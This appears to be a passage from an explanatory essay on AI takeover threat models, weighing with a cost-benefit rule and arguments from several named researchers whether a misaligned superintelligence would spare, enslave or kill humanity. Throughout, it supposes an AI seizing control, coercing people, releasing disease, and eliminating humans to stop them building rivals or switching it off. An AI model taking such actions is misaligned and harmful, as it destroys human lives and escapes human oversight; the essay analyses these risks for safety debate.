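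In the example, the AI pays people 4 for their goods, so forcing them to work is better for it only if feeding and guarding them costs less than 4. If it has already pushed their pay down to the cost of food, forcing them to work saves nothing on pay, though it might get more work out of them. The lowest wage in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model is zero, so the model leaves out the cost of keeping a worker alive. An AI has to pay that cost whether or not its workers are free. If feeding, housing and guarding them costs more than the 10 they produce, the AI is better off without workers.

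### How little people need

An AI that gained little from people might still spare them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts for everyone understates what it would give up, because it counts only the energy in the food that people eat. Farms and pasture cover about a third of the world's land and receive roughly ten thousand times that much energy as sunlight, nearly all of which is lost before it becomes food.

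The table shows how much land eight billion people would need in different circumstances. The last two rows assume solar farms that produce an average of 20 watts per square metre of ground.

| How people live | Land needed (square kilometres) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| On today's farms and pasture | 50 million | 34% |
| As densely as in Bangladesh | 6.2 million | 4% |
| On indoor food that takes 20 units of electricity for each unit of food energy | 800,000 | 0.5% |
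| On food made from electricity with no losses | 40,000 | 0.03% |

Bangladesh has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density everyone would fit on 4 per cent of the world's land, or a little over 5 per cent of the land that isn't ice or barren. These figures understate the land needed to support people living this way, because Bangladesh imports much of its wheat and cooking oil from farmland elsewhere. The last row is a physical limit that nobody knows how to reach.

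So the resources needed to spare people depend on how much effort the AI would put into it. Leaving them on their present farms would use a third of the land. A superintelligence could probably feed them from less than a hundredth of the land, but it would first have to build power stations and indoor farms, and people would still need food in the meantime. Sparing them would therefore be the greatest burden soon after a takeover, when the AI had only Earth's resources and was in the greatest hurry to build.

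The gain from killing everyone looks much smaller to an AI that expects to settle other galaxies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that it might increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought sparing people would reduce those resources mainly by delaying the AI. Industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. An AI that starts a month late reaches slightly fewer galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach, but it has billions of years to reach the rest.

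Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks even preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, if that is possible and people would count it as survival.

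Soares points out that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things. He recalled, without rechecking, that burning the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. A rough calculation gives a similar result, with everything alive on land yielding about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. But the Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the AI would gain little. An AI with no concern for people might still burn everything, but even slight concern might be enough to stop it.

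### Caring a little

Once an AI was rich, even slight concern for people could easily be a stronger reason to spare them than trade. Suppose it would give up a billionth of its income to keep people alive and well. If its income were a trillion a year in the units of the land example, W would be 1,000, more than ten times the 94 it would gain by taking the land instead of trading. If its income were only 10,000, W would be 0.00001, far too little to outweigh that gain. People would be safest with such an AI after it had grown rich, but it might not spare them before then.

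Christiano thinks an AI is fairly likely to care at least slightly about the civilisation that made it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, on gods they don't believe in and on the fair treatment of fictional characters. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it might develop such concern. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10. But because sparing people would take so few resources, he thinks a slight wish for them to die would matter just as much as a slight wish for them to live.

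In a follow-up interview for the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny amount of concern would be enough, but he argued that creating it would be as hard as creating complete concern. To build a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, someone still has to write all of Windows 11. Soares likewise thinks that making an AI care slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

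The comparison with Windows works if only exactly the right kind of concern would save people, because training is unlikely to produce that by accident. It works less well if many rough approximations would also save them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most would not. People who love nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that was fond of people might similarly want to change them. An AI that wanted people to have what they asked for might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. One that cared about all living things equally might build a paradise for nematode worms, since they outnumber every other kind of animal.

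Most of these examples show that slight concern could lead to a bad future, not that it would leave everyone dead. The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival. In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like people, but he would count replacing people with an improved copy as killing them. He also allowed that people might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, and said he hadn't thought much about which was more likely because he cared more about losing the rest of the universe.

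In the alien zoo scenario, people are the goods being traded. An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them, or store scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. Greenblatt and Soares both find this plausible. The trade requires aliens who care about these particular people and wouldn't rather spend the money on something else. One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that many aliens would buy people if they could create a trillion other happy beings instead.

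Greenblatt estimates about an 85 per cent chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI would have such a reason and that it would be enough. The same reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and nobody has measured anything that could settle the disagreement.

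Greenblatt describes several ways in which a slight reason to spare people might fail to protect them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. It might never get round to such a minor goal, as often happens with people and organisations. Or several AIs might be racing each other, so that one that slowed down to protect people would lose a large share of all resources to the others. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"* adds that such races could change AIs' goals. If AIs keep building new AIs before they learn to cooperate, the AIs whose goals survive may be those that use no resources on people.

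### The danger of leaving people alone

Soares thinks the risk that people would build a rival superintelligence would be reason enough to kill them, because watching everyone forever would be harder than getting rid of them. In the rule, this adds the cost of guarding against people, R, to the right-hand side, so the AI leaves them alone only if

G + W ≥ V − C + R.

If people's land were worth 3 a year to the AI and trade with them were worth 6, the AI would gain 3 a year by sparing them. If it also had to spend 5 a year guarding them, it would lose 2 a year, and only concern for their welfare could make up the difference.

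R would depend on how strong the AI was. A commenter on Soares's post estimated that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI could also take away the computers and chip factories needed to build a rival, which would be less drastic than killing everyone who knew how to use them. These arguments are persuasive for an AI that has been in control for some time, but weaker for one that has barely won, can't yet watch everyone and knows that people are looking for a way to switch it off.

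For this reason both Christiano and Greenblatt expect many of the deaths to come from the struggle for power rather than from a later decision about land. A weak AI might release a disease because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning, or carry out a threat to make people give in. If industrial growth didn't wipe people out, Greenblatt would expect the takeover to kill about a quarter of them on average. Counting every cause, he guesses that about half of all people would die after a takeover by misaligned AI, with a 25 per cent chance that nobody would survive.

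In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks that an average of one half is misleading. He doubts that people would let growing industry kill them without fighting back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI planning to expand until Earth was unlivable would have to expect resistance from nearly everyone. It could avoid that by sparing people from the start or by killing them before they could organise. The less it gained from having people around, the more tempting it would be to kill them.
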